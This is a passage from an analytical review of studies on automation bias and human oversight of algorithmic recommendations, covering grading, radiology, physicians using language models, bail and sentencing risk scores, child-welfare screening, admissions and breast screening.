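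The last mechanism is diffused responsibility, where a person does less of a job because she shares it with a colleague or the machine. If this happens, a second reviewer should catch fewer extra errors than one would expect from doubling the staff, and people who feel personally answerable should check more. In the simulator, students who said that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds, with correlations of at least 0.44. Skitka then ran the task with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs, and the pairs did no better. The average across both groups was 1.85 of six unannounced events missed and 3.25 of six wrong instructions followed. The co-pilots also had multiplication problems to solve, so the experiment tested a busy second person, which is perhaps the kind most offices have.

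Mosier, Skitka and Heers gave airline pilots in a simulator instructions meant to make them feel accountable for their performance. The instructions made no significant difference, but pilots who reported feeling accountable, regardless of the instructions they received, double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. The researchers made this comparison after the fact, so it may only show that careful pilots tend both to feel accountable and to check the automation.

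These mechanisms are hard to separate in practice. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, describe automation bias as the product of technical, psychological, social and normative factors that can interact. For example, most of these factors affect a tired reviewer who has forty seconds per file and a pre-filled answer on her screen.

### The same wrong grade from a colleague and from an AI

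To test whether people defer to machines in particular, an experimenter has to keep the advice the same and change only its source. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports such an experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student's exercise, a list marking each of its five answers correct or incorrect, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. The researchers randomly attributed this grade to a human colleague or an AI grader. The teachers then gave their own grades.

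The proposed grade was always wrong by three points. It was too low in the harsh version, where the student had four right answers and deserved 8, and too high in the lenient version, where the student had one right answer and deserved 2.

When the grade was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if they thought it came from an AI. Their final grades were on average 1.58 points from the fair grade when the original was labelled as an AI's and 1.38 points when it was labelled as a colleague's. The difference is 0.20 points, or about 14% of the gap for grades labelled as a colleague's. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas et al. estimated the difference at 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), or 22% of that gap.

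When the grade was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference. The gap was 1.93 points under the colleague label and 1.81 under the AI label, with an adjusted difference of −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41). That interval includes the effect found for harsh grades, so this result alone does not show that the label stops mattering when the grade is lenient. But an analysis of both versions together found that the label's effect differed between harsh and lenient grades.

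The label had a small effect compared with the error teachers made under both labels. A teacher who left the proposed 5 unchanged would be three points off, and the average teacher was still about one and a half to two points off, even though simple arithmetic gave the right answer. This looks like anchoring. However, no group graded the work without a proposed grade, and some teachers may have disagreed that four right answers out of five deserved an 8.

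Goulas and colleagues attribute more than half of the harsh-grade effect to teachers' belief that the AI was competent. I doubt this explanation because the teachers rated the grader's ability only after giving their own grade. They also rated the AI's ability lower than the colleague's on average in both versions, though the gap was smaller when the grade was harsh. The effect appeared mainly among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, but the estimates for some of these groups overlap with those for their counterparts.

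Nobody has shown that the result on harsh grades carries over to lending or benefits. If it does, reviewers would be least likely to correct wrongful refusals, the errors that hurt applicants most.

### People who intervened least where the advice was worst

Reviewers can also fail while working quite hard. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people in Switzerland, mostly students, to predict how American high-school students had scored on a national maths test. Participants received nine facts about each student, such as family income group and favourite subject, and a recommended score from either a statistical model or another person. The researchers chose almost identical recommendations from the two sources and told participants that both sources were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average.

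The recommendation automatically became the final prediction for 108 participants, while the other 184 could change it. These 184 made changes 63% of the time, by an average of 6.9 percentiles across all their predictions, so they were not simply accepting the recommendations. Their changes made the predictions slightly worse, with an average error of 18.0 percentiles, compared with 17.4 for participants who could change nothing.

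Participants also did not focus their changes on the recommendations that most needed them. Sele and Chugunova looked separately at the worst quarter of recommendations, which were off by at least 26 percentiles. Participants adjusted 60% of these, compared with 64% of the rest. Their adjustments were also smaller, at 9.6 percentiles compared with 11.3.

This is probably because participants had only the same nine facts as the model. If a student with an unpromising profile does very well on the test, the model will be far off, but its recommendation will look sensible to anyone reading the profile. Participants had no contradicting evidence to notice, and they did the same with recommendations from another person, so most of this isn't automation bias in the strict sense. A smaller part does look like automation bias, because when participants changed a recommendation, they moved it about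 0.9 percentiles further if it came from a person than if a near-identical one came from the model.

A bank would get this result if it asked loan officers to check a credit score using only the data that went into it.

### Wrong suggestions for radiologists

Wrong advice affects experts too, even though they have more knowledge and experience than students. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it. The researchers made 12 of the remaining 40 suggestions wrong.

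| Experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, more experienced radiologists did much better, but even the most experienced group rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly. Inexperienced radiologists were also more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that overstated how suspicious a mammogram was.

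I would not treat the whole 60-point drop as the effect of the advice, because the table compares different mammograms, not radiologists with and without advice. If the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were harder, the radiologists would have done worse on them anyway. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that the radiologists were reacting to a simulated system, and that the results cannot be generalised directly to practice.

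*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a small study with the comparison that Dratsch and colleagues lacked. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI marks, some of which falsely indicated aneurysms. On scans with false marks, inexperienced readers gave the "unremarkable" rating in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers gave it 19 times under both conditions. With so few readers in each group, one expert who was unusually resistant to the AI's marks could explain much of the last result, but the effect was smaller in more experienced groups, as in mammography.

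### Advice from language models

A language model can give reasons and cite sources for its answer, which might help a reviewer tell good advice from bad. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered case questions alone and then with a model's help, producing 736 pairs of answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

The study also separated answers by whether the reader thought that at least one cited source supported them:

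| | No supporting citation | Supporting citation |
|---|---|---|
| Physician was wrong, model was right: physician adopted its answer | 34% | 77% |
| Physician was right, model was wrong: physician kept her own answer | 92% | 35% |

Physicians accepted wrong advice 8% of the time when it had no supporting citation and 65% of the time when it had one. Their acceptance of correct advice also rose, but by less, so the gap between the two rates fell from 26 percentage points to 12. Citations seem to have made the physicians trust the advice more without helping them judge which advice was correct.

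This comparison is not randomised. The participants themselves rated whether a source supported the answer, and someone who finds an answer convincing may be more inclined to see support for it.

*AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on using language models for second opinions, summarises several randomised trials. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion before or after theirs. But doctors with AI did not clearly do better than the AI alone. An earlier trial by Goh and colleagues found no significant improvement when doctors had access to GPT-4, although GPT-4 did well by itself. The doctors in these trials showed under-reliance, because they had good advice and did not get its full benefit.

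### Advice that fits a stereotype

Reviewers may be selective about which advice they follow. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) uses the term "selective adherence" for following advice more readily when it matches a stereotype about the affected person's group. A reviewer who accepts a high fraud score for an immigrant but questions the same score for somebody else adds discrimination to the system, even if the scores are fair.

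Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands. In the first, 605 participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than one from a human expert. The second, with 904 participants, found the same and also tested selective adherence. Participants followed advice more often when it matched a group stereotype, and they did so about equally for algorithmic and human advice.

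The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, again found no special deference to algorithms, but it did not replicate selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a scandal had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination. Dutch authorities had wrongly accused thousands of families, many from ethnic minorities, of childcare benefit fraud, and an algorithm had played a part. This explanation is plausible, but both the kind of participant and the timing had changed, so the experiment cannot show which mattered. The earlier effect might also have been a chance finding. These mixed results are enough reason to check for selective adherence in a real system, but not to assume it is there.

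Reviewers can also let through a system's discrimination. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. Gaudeul and colleagues' 2025 report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, found that the professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one programmed to be fair, and that their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Decisions made with the fair AI were less biased by gender, but the professionals' own biases still influenced them.

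The reviewers probably could not have done much better by looking at one case at a time. If a system takes a few points off every woman's score, each recommendation will still look reasonable next to that applicant's file, because many men have similar scores. The pattern appears only when somebody compares hundreds of cases.

### The 227 radiologists who gained nothing from a better AI

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, used real chest X-rays and an AI whose errors occurred naturally. In their study, 227 professional radiologists assessed cases from a set of 324 Stanford patients, with or without the AI's estimates and with or without the patient's clinical history, which the AI never saw. For each condition, they estimated the probability that the patient had it and said whether to follow up.

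Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers used the average opinion of five specialists as the right answer. By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. A decision-maker who perfectly combined the AI's estimate with a radiologist's own would have been more accurate than 86% of them.

Showing radiologists the AI's estimates did not significantly improve their average accuracy, even though their own estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's. The AI made them more accurate when it was confident that a condition was absent and less accurate when its estimate was somewhere in the middle, and these effects cancelled out. Giving them the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%.

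Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two reasoning errors. Both are easier to follow in odds than in percentages. Odds of 1 to 4 mean one ill patient for every four healthy ones, or a 20% probability of illness.

The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that they gave it a weight of 0.26 and their own evidence a weight of 0.88, where 1 would be correct for both. Suppose a radiologist's own reading gives odds of 1 to 4 that a patient is ill, and the AI then produces a result that is 16 times as common in ill patients as in healthy ones who look the same to her. She should multiply her odds by 16, which gives 16 to 4, or a probability of 80%. Because the weight acts as an exponent, rounding the two weights to 0.25 and 1 means she instead multiplies her odds by the fourth root of 16, which is 2. That gives 2 to 4, or 33%.

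This error wastes good evidence, but on its own it can't make her decisions worse than they would be without the AI, because she still adjusts her judgment in the right direction. The harm comes from treating the AI's evidence as independent of her own when both come largely from the same X-ray.

Suppose that 10% of patients have a condition, and an AI estimates a 30% chance that a particular patient has it. For someone who knows only the 10% base rate, the AI's estimate raises the odds from 1:9 to 3:7, multiplying them by about 3.9. The radiologist has already looked at the X-ray and also arrived at 30%. If she and the AI both based their estimates on the same faint shadow, the AI's estimate gives her no new evidence, and she should stay at 30%. If she treats it as fully independent evidence, she goes up to 62%. Even if she gives it a quarter of that weight, she goes up to 38%.

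She may even need to lower her estimate. Suppose she rates 100 patients at 30%, of whom 30 are ill and 70 healthy. The AI gives most of the ill patients a high score, and gives a score of 30% to only 6 of the ill and 28 of the healthy. Of those 34 patients, 6 are ill, or 18%. A score of 30% from the AI is therefore mild evidence against illness, and she should lower her estimate to 18%. Instead she raises it to 38%. If she orders a follow-up whenever the probability exceeds a third, the AI has led her to order one that she would rightly have skipped.

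Of the models Agarwal and colleagues compared, only the one with both errors reproduced the harm from middling AI scores. Their preregistered plan did not include these comparisons, so I am more confident in the finding of no average improvement than in the exact explanation. Results also varied a lot between radiologists, and 48% of them did improve with the AI.

A different group of doctors made similar mistakes. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, gave 372 Danish primary care physicians written cases of possible urinary tract infection. Each physician made a diagnosis, saw a test result and then reconsidered. The researchers described the result either as an AI prediction or as a dipstick test, a familiar urine test strip, with the same accuracy for both. Physicians changed their estimates 41% less in response to the AI than to the dipstick, and about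 a third largely ignored the AI. When the AI users saw a second, redundant result, they counted the same information twice, as the radiologists had.

### When people rely too much and when they rely too little

Some of the conflict between these results comes from what the researchers counted. Under-reliance cannot appear in an experiment where all the advice is wrong, as in the grading study, but participants have many opportunities to under-rely on advice that is usually better than their own judgment, as with the chest X-rays.

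Measuring over-reliance and under-reliance requires two numbers. The catch rate is the share of the system's wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and the wrong-reversal rate is the share of its right outputs that the reviewer changes to wrong ones. When the system suggested mammogram categories to the inexperienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study, they had a catch rate of 19.8% and a wrong-reversal rate of 20.3%. Somebody who accepted four in five suggestions at random, and always knew the right answer when rejecting a wrong one, would have scored about the same. These radiologists relied on the system both too much and too little because they could hardly tell when it was right. The very experienced group caught 45.5% of errors and reversed 17.7% of right suggestions, so they could tell right suggestions from wrong ones to some extent.

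Making the inexperienced reviewers more or less trusting would not have solved their problem, because a more sceptical reviewer with no better judgement catches more of the machine's errors but also rejects more of its correct advice.

Still, some conditions do seem to push people one way or the other. De-Arteaga and colleagues point to the type of task and the level of automation as signs of which bias will dominate. In the experiments above, over-reliance was worst when:

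- the reviewer had little experience of her own
- the system proposed a finished answer, such as a category or a marked spot on a scan
- the reviewer had to go and look for the contradicting evidence while doing something else

Under-reliance was more common among professionals who had formed a view of the case before considering the machine's advice, or who had a familiar alternative. Agarwal and colleagues' AI gave a probability, and the radiologist decided how to use it. The Danish physicians knew and trusted dipsticks. Sele and Chugunova note from earlier work that people may also turn against an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. Their own participants never learned whether a recommendation had been right, and preferred the algorithm to an equally accurate human in 66% of choices.

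This explanation is tentative because the experiments differ in many ways at once. Nobody has run an experiment with the same radiologists and the same AI that varies only whether the AI shows a probability or a category. Such an experiment would test part of the explanation fairly cheaply.

An employer or hospital also has to ask how closely these tasks resemble the work its own reviewers do, and the most obvious difference is the error rate. The advice was wrong in all of the grading cases, in 12 of the last 40 mammograms and in 12 of the 100 simulator events. Errors were much rarer in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a randomised trial in which pathologists assessed lung samples with and without AI. The AI's output was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, or 2.3%. In 12 observations, the trial counted a pathologist as harmed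 by adopting a wrong output.

Twelve out of 120 is much better than the mammography result, and goes against the idea that reviewers always stop paying attention when errors are rare. But the trial used a strict definition of harm, and its pathologists knew they were in a study. It doesn't show how the same people would perform in routine work during their second year of using the product.

Laboratory tasks also make some errors unusually easy to find. The simulator's gauges were never wrong, and the teachers had a list of which answers were correct. A caseworker may have to telephone a former employer to get evidence that good. But participants in experiments have less reason to look for errors, since no patient or applicant suffers if they're careless. Agarwal and colleagues' results offer some reassurance about this. Paying radiologists for accuracy made no significant difference, and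 their assessments were about as good as the ones Stanford's radiologists had originally made of the same patients.

At work, a reviewer may also have to explain to a manager why she overrode the system, but not why she agreed with it. None of these experiments reproduced that pressure, which would probably make her follow more wrong advice than the participants did.

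## What happened when judges, doctors and caseworkers were given scores

Simulations suggest that risk scores could substantially improve court decisions. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) used records of real bail cases to simulate replacing judges' decisions with an algorithm's. They estimated that this could cut pretrial misconduct, mainly missed court dates, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing misconduct.

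A court that adopts a score usually keeps its judges, who can ignore it. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed courts' use of scores and concluded that the scores had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing.

Most of these tools simply add up points for facts such as age, past convictions and pending charges. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools that compared pairs of released defendants, one who went on to miss court or be arrested and one who did not. The tools would give the first defendant the higher score in 64% to 73% of such pairs, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A judge who departs from the score could therefore do much better or much worse than the tool.

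### Kentucky's judges returned to their old habits

A 2011 Kentucky law made risk assessment a mandatory part of every bail decision, though judges could still depart from it. Megan Stevenson studied the effects in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, using more than a million criminal cases. Judges changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly. Even these changes wore off over time as judges returned to their previous habits.

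Missed court dates and crime before trial also increased. Some increase is expected when a court releases more people, but the simulations had predicted better results. If the scores had helped judges choose whom to release, Kentucky could have released more people without more misconduct.

Other things in Kentucky's courts may have changed around the same time, so it is hard to tell whether the scores caused the first shift. The drift back is more informative, because the assessment was still mandatory when judges stopped acting on it.

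In a study of Kentucky's reform, the economist Alex Albright found that judges overrode the recommended default in favour of harsher bail conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes this earlier study.

### Virginia's judges spared the young

Virginia began using risk scores in felony sentencing in the early 2000s. For nonviolent offenders, a score below a cutoff led to a recommendation against jail or prison. For sex offenders, a score above a cutoff raised the top of the recommended sentencing range. Judges made the final decision in both cases.

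Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, tested whether judges paid attention to risk scores by comparing defendants just above and just below the cutoff for recommending diversion. These defendants are much alike, so a sudden jump in sentences at the cutoff is probably an effect of the recommendation. Nonviolent offenders who narrowly qualified for diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The judges were clearly using the score, but they still diverted fewer than half of the people recommended for diversion.

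To test whether the scheme as a whole did any good, which the cutoff comparison can't show, Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants the tool covered with defendants it didn't, before and after its introduction. Total incarceration of nonviolent offenders did not change, because judges jailed more high scorers and fewer low scorers. If the scores had helped judges pick out the people most likely to reoffend, this change should have reduced reoffending, but Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that it did. As in Kentucky, judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

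Age explains much of this. Young people reoffend more, so the tool gave them higher scores, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. After judges began using the tool, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants', and their sentences became 12% longer by the same comparison. When Stevenson and Doleac simulated judges following every recommendation, the relative increases were 15 percentage points and 53%.

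Not all these departures are errors. A judge who keeps a 19-year-old out of prison may know that he is likely to reoffend but consider him less to blame than a 40-year-old. In the published version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) concluded that strict adherence to the scores would have meant less incarceration overall but longer sentences for the young. Whether that is an improvement depends on the purpose of sentencing, which a risk score cannot determine.

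Some departures from the scores are much harder to defend. Judges were more likely to be lenient with a high-scoring white defendant than with a Black defendant who had the same score. Racial disparities in sentencing grew in the courts that responded most to the tool.

### The few bail judges who beat the algorithm

Bail is a better place to test overrides, because the law often gives judges a narrower goal. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a large mid-Atlantic city where judges must release most defendants while minimizing missed court dates and new arrests. They are not allowed to use bail to punish.

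Each judge gets a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. The recommendation is to detain if the score for a new arrest is 6, and to release if it is lower. The judge can override the recommendation for any reason. The report also lists facts that the algorithm doesn't use, such as the details of the charge, where the defendant lives, and any concerns a pretrial officer has noted.

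Angelova and colleagues examined 37,855 cases that 62 judges handled between 2016 and 2020. The judges overrode 54% of recommendations to detain and 12% of recommendations to release, or 18% overall. Recommendations to release were about five times as common, so harsh overrides still outnumbered lenient ones, by roughly 3,800 to 3,300.

To test whether the overrides helped, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Comparing misconduct rates alone would favor strict judges, who usually see less misconduct because they release fewer people. The researchers estimated that if the court had released the lowest-scoring 80% or so of defendants, 13.8% of those released would have missed court or been arrested. A judge who also released 80% and had a misconduct rate of 16% would have chosen worse than the algorithm. Because cases reached judges almost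 at random, the researchers could use the more lenient judges' records to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released.

On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, about 15% more than the average rate. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 10% did better. An estimated 69% did worse than they would have by picking people to release at random.

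The claim about random choice is the least certain of these. It depends on an estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would have missed court or been arrested if everyone had been released, compared with 15.9% of those whom judges did release. Since judges released 83% of defendants, this implies a rate of only about 9% among those detained, which would mean the judges were jailing the lower-risk defendants. But the 14.7% estimate has a standard error of one percentage point. If the true figure is 15.9%, which is well within the range of error, the detained defendants were as risky as those released, and the judges' result would still be poor but less surprising.

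The 10% figure, about six of the 62 judges, is uncertain too. Its standard error is 6 points, so the real share could be close to zero or as high as a fifth. Angelova and colleagues also had too little data on most individual judges to identify the good ones reliably, so a court could not use these results to pick six people and let only them override.

As a group, the better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants with similar records. The two groups had similar politics and years of experience, though far fewer of the better judges had worked in law enforcement. They differed in how they used facts outside the algorithm. The weaker judges were more likely to detain people with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of misconduct, and gave too little weight to warning signs that do predict it. In a survey, the better judges put more weight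 on mental health, drug use and what a defendant could afford to pay, while the weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race.

### A randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a pretrial tool that adds up points for nine factors. Imai and colleagues (2023) and Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) analysed a trial that randomly varied whether the judge saw the PSA's recommendation in each of 1,891 cases. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call it the first randomised field trial of a risk score's effect on judges.

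Judges who saw the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) recommendation followed it 70% of the time. But seeing it made no significant difference to false positives or false negatives for reoffending, and this held across gender and race. As with recruiters who agree with a hiring tool, the 70% agreement rate doesn't measure how much the PSA influenced the judges.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the trial reasonably powered and read the result as a sign that the technology is far from transforming criminal justice. The result does make a transformation unlikely, but it is weaker evidence against a small benefit. With about 945 cases in each group and a reoffending rate of 30%, the margin of error on the difference between groups is about 4 percentage points either way, so the trial would probably not have detected a drop in reoffending from 30% to 27%.

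Ben-Michael and colleagues also compared the judges' decisions with the PSA's recommendations alone, in a court where the choice was between release on a signature, a small cash bond or a large one. Following the PSA alone would have led to more errors than the judges made, and in particular to cash bonds for more people who did not reoffend. These judges were therefore right to use their discretion, whereas most judges in the city Angelova and colleagues studied would have done better without it. Part of the difference may be that the PSA's recommendations were often too harsh, which made them easier to improve on.

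### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners take reports of possible child abuse or neglect and decide which ones the county should investigate. A screening tool gives each report a score from 1 to 20 that estimates the long-term risk to the child. Screeners see the score and can override it, but they need a supervisor's approval to override the highest scores.

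For a time, a software fault gave some families the wrong score, which let De-Arteaga and colleagues compare how screeners treated right and wrong scores in real work. According to Lee and colleagues' summary, screeners followed the tool less often when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

The screeners could do this because they had information that had not passed through the faulty calculation. The score comes from county records, but a screener also hears the caller describe what happened, can ask questions, and can look up the family's history herself. A low score would look wrong to her if the caller had just described a serious injury to a small child.

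The screeners may not have suspected a fault, though. A screener who makes up her own mind from the call and hardly looks at the score will agree with it less often when it is wrong, because a wrong score has less to do with the family she is hearing about. This helps protect the family, but it is a different skill from spotting errors, and it would also lead her to ignore some correct scores.

The study measured errors against the score the tool should have given, not against what later happened to the child. Another study of the county, by Cheng and colleagues (2022), looked at fairness. According to Lee and colleagues, the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between the rates at which Black and white children were selected for investigation, and the workers' judgement narrowed it to 9%. These figures don't show whether the workers chose the right families.

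### Two scores for the same university applicant

Two models can be equally accurate overall and still give the same person different scores. The score an official sees then depends on a more or less arbitrary choice by whoever built the system. Lee and colleagues tested whether this choice affects who gets into a selective US university.

In the 2022 admissions cycle, the university's admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each application. The scores, which a model calculated from the university's past decisions, were meant to help officers decide where to focus. The university did not admit or reject anyone automatically based on a score. Officers also had recommendation letters and school counsellors' reports, which the model did not have.

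Lee and colleagues built two versions of the model, one trained on a single year of applications and one on two years. The versions were about equally accurate but gave different scores to 14,305 of 19,545 applicants (73%). Officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random for each applicant. This avoided the ethical problem of deliberately showing a bad score, since neither version was known to be worse.

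Among applicants to whom the models gave different scores, the university admitted about 4.4% when officers saw the higher score and 4.0% when they saw the lower one. The difference of 0.42 percentage points was not statistically significant. It also didn't grow steadily as the gap between the two scores widened, as it should have if officers were relying on the score they saw.

The result is slightly less reassuring than it sounds. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval is about 1.1 percentage points, and the admission rate is only 4%. The experiment therefore does not rule out that an applicant with the luckier score was about a quarter more likely to be admitted than one with the unlucky score.

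We also can't tell from the experiment whether the officers were right to resist the score, because selective admissions has no agreed correct answer and no group of officers worked without a score. Lee and colleagues point out that officers may have given the score little weight, or may have relied on it but ignored small differences.

### Breast screening in Sweden

In the Swedish trial, the software advised radiologists and also determined how many of them read each mammogram. In many European screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram independently. In the AI group, the software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Examinations scored 10 went to two radiologists and the rest to one. The software also marked suspicious areas on the images, and the radiologists decided whether to call the woman back for more tests.

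A trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported breast screening or the usual reading by two radiologists. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. AI-supported screening found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for the usual reading, and produced no more false alarms. The remaining cancers, which were found between screening rounds, were 12% less common in the AI group, but that difference was not statistically significant.

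Interim results had shown a 44% cut in the number of readings. If the usual arrangement takes two readings per examination, the AI group averaged 1.12, so about 88% of women in that group had a single reader. The software determined which women got only one reading. The radiologist could still call any of them back, but if she and the software both missed an abnormality, there was no second reader to catch it.

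To compare the two main results as numbers of women, suppose the usual arrangement finds 738 cancers out of 1,000 and the other 262 appear between rounds. With 12% fewer interval cancers, the AI group would have about 231. If those 231 are the 19.5% of cancers that screening missed, screening must have found about 950. The AI group would then have roughly 210 more cancers found at screening, but only about 30 fewer appearing before the next round.

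Most of the extra cancers detected would not have surfaced within the follow-up period. Some would have appeared later, and finding them early may have helped, but others might never have caused harm. The gain in detection is real, but the rise from 73.8% to 80.5% overstates the known benefit to patients.

Even so, this is the clearest success among the field studies. The hospitals needed far fewer readings and did not miss more cancers. The trial compared two whole workflows, so it can't separate the effect of the marks on the images from the effect of reserving second readers for the riskiest cases. It also doesn't show how often radiologists disagreed with the software, or who was right when they did.

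### How the settings compare

| Setting | Method | Departures from the score | Did departures help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia sentencing | Cutoffs; before and after | Over half of recommended diversions | They spared young people; no detectable gain in public safety |
| Mid-Atlantic bail | Near-random assignment of judges | 18% of cases | Made results worse for about 90% of judges |
| PSA trial | Randomised | 30% of cases | Probably, since the PSA alone would have made more errors |
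| Allegheny hotline | Software fault | More often when the score was wrong | Probably, at least for wrong scores |
| University admissions | Randomised | No recommendation to depart from | No agreed right answer |
| Swedish screening | Randomised | Not measured separately | Unknown |

Only three of these studies used random assignment, and they randomised what people saw or how they worked, not the overrides themselves. Reviewers choose which cases to override, so those cases differ from the rest in ways the data may not record.

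Before-and-after studies are also hard to interpret because a court may adopt a risk tool as part of a wider effort to jail fewer people. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies in which risk tools were associated with lower odds of incarceration. The odds ratio was 0.63, which would lower an incarceration rate of 30% to about 21%. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and the one randomised trial found no significant change in errors.

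Comparisons at a cutoff are more convincing, but they apply only to people near it. Virginia's cutoff therefore provides little evidence about how judges treated defendants with very low or very high scores. In all the court studies, researchers also cannot observe what detained people would have done if released. Most of the studies measure arrests or convictions, which depend partly on where the police look.

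### Private information

The obvious explanation for a good override is that the reviewer had information the model lacked. Allegheny's screeners had the phone call, and the best bail judges used facts about mental health and drug use. Lee and colleagues describe a randomised trial at Georgia State University in which advisers used an algorithm to find students who needed help. About two-thirds of the advisers' interventions plausibly drew on context the algorithm lacked. By contrast, participants in Sele and Chugunova's experiment had only the same facts as the model, and they made its predictions slightly worse.

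All 62 judges in the mid-Atlantic city got the same kind of report, so extra information can't fully explain why some made better decisions than others. They usually decided before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes and rarely included questions to the defendant. The better and worse judges therefore had nearly the same information beyond the score, and most of them made worse decisions with it than they would have made by following the score alone.

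The same thing seems to happen in hiring. In a study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), cited by Angelova and colleagues, managers who often overrode an algorithm's hiring recommendations ended up with worse employees, even though the managers, unlike the algorithm, could meet the candidates.

Reviewers seem to need information the algorithm lacks to override it well, but they also have to know which of that information matters. An out-of-state address, for example, was not among the algorithm's inputs, but it was nearly useless.

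### Feedback on outcomes

Reviewers might learn which facts matter if they found out how their decisions turned out. Laboratory work offers some support for this. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that members of the public predicted reoffending fairly well in an experiment where they learned immediately whether each prediction was right, and considerably worse in experiments without this feedback.

Bail judges get much poorer feedback. They see outcomes only for the defendants they release, just as lenders see outcomes only for the applicants they approve. That doesn't seem to be enough to learn from. In Angelova and colleagues' data, the judges who were better at overriding scores had about as many years on the job as the others.

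Some feedback even made decisions worse. After handling a single case in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, the weaker judges became more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants, and their results did not improve.

No field study has given some reviewers regular, complete feedback and withheld it from others, so its effect on overrides is unknown. Radiologists may be able to learn more from their decisions than judges can, because follow-up tests show which of the women they called back had cancer, and some of the cancers they miss are found later. The Swedish trial did not test whether radiologists learn from this feedback.

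### Incentives

In Stevenson and Doleac's interviews, many Virginia judges said that a judge faces worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for jailing someone who would not have reoffended. A risk score can change this, because a judge who releases a "low-risk" defendant can cite the score if the defendant reoffends.

Virginia's results for sex offenders fit this idea. The tool could only recommend longer sentences, and only for people with high scores, yet sentences for sex offenders fell overall. Stevenson and Doleac suggest this may be because low scores gave judges cover to be lenient. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, tested the idea more directly by comparing bail cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. In borderline cases, a recommendation of leniency made lenient decisions 30–40% more common. Albright interprets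 this to mean that the recommendation made a mistake less damaging for the judge.

Incentives therefore explain well how often people follow a score and in which direction they depart from it, but they explain less well whether the departures are right. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) looked at bail judges who faced competitive elections. These judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote and went back to normal shortly afterwards, but misconduct before trial hardly changed.

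## Calculating whether a reviewer lowers the risk, and for which cases

Judges' overrides made bail decisions worse in one American city and probably improved them in another court, so an organisation can't assume that adding a reviewer will reduce errors. It can calculate the effect from three rates: the system's error rate (e); the reviewer's catch rate (c), which is the share of errors she corrects; and her wrong-reversal rate (f), which is the share of correct outputs she makes wrong.

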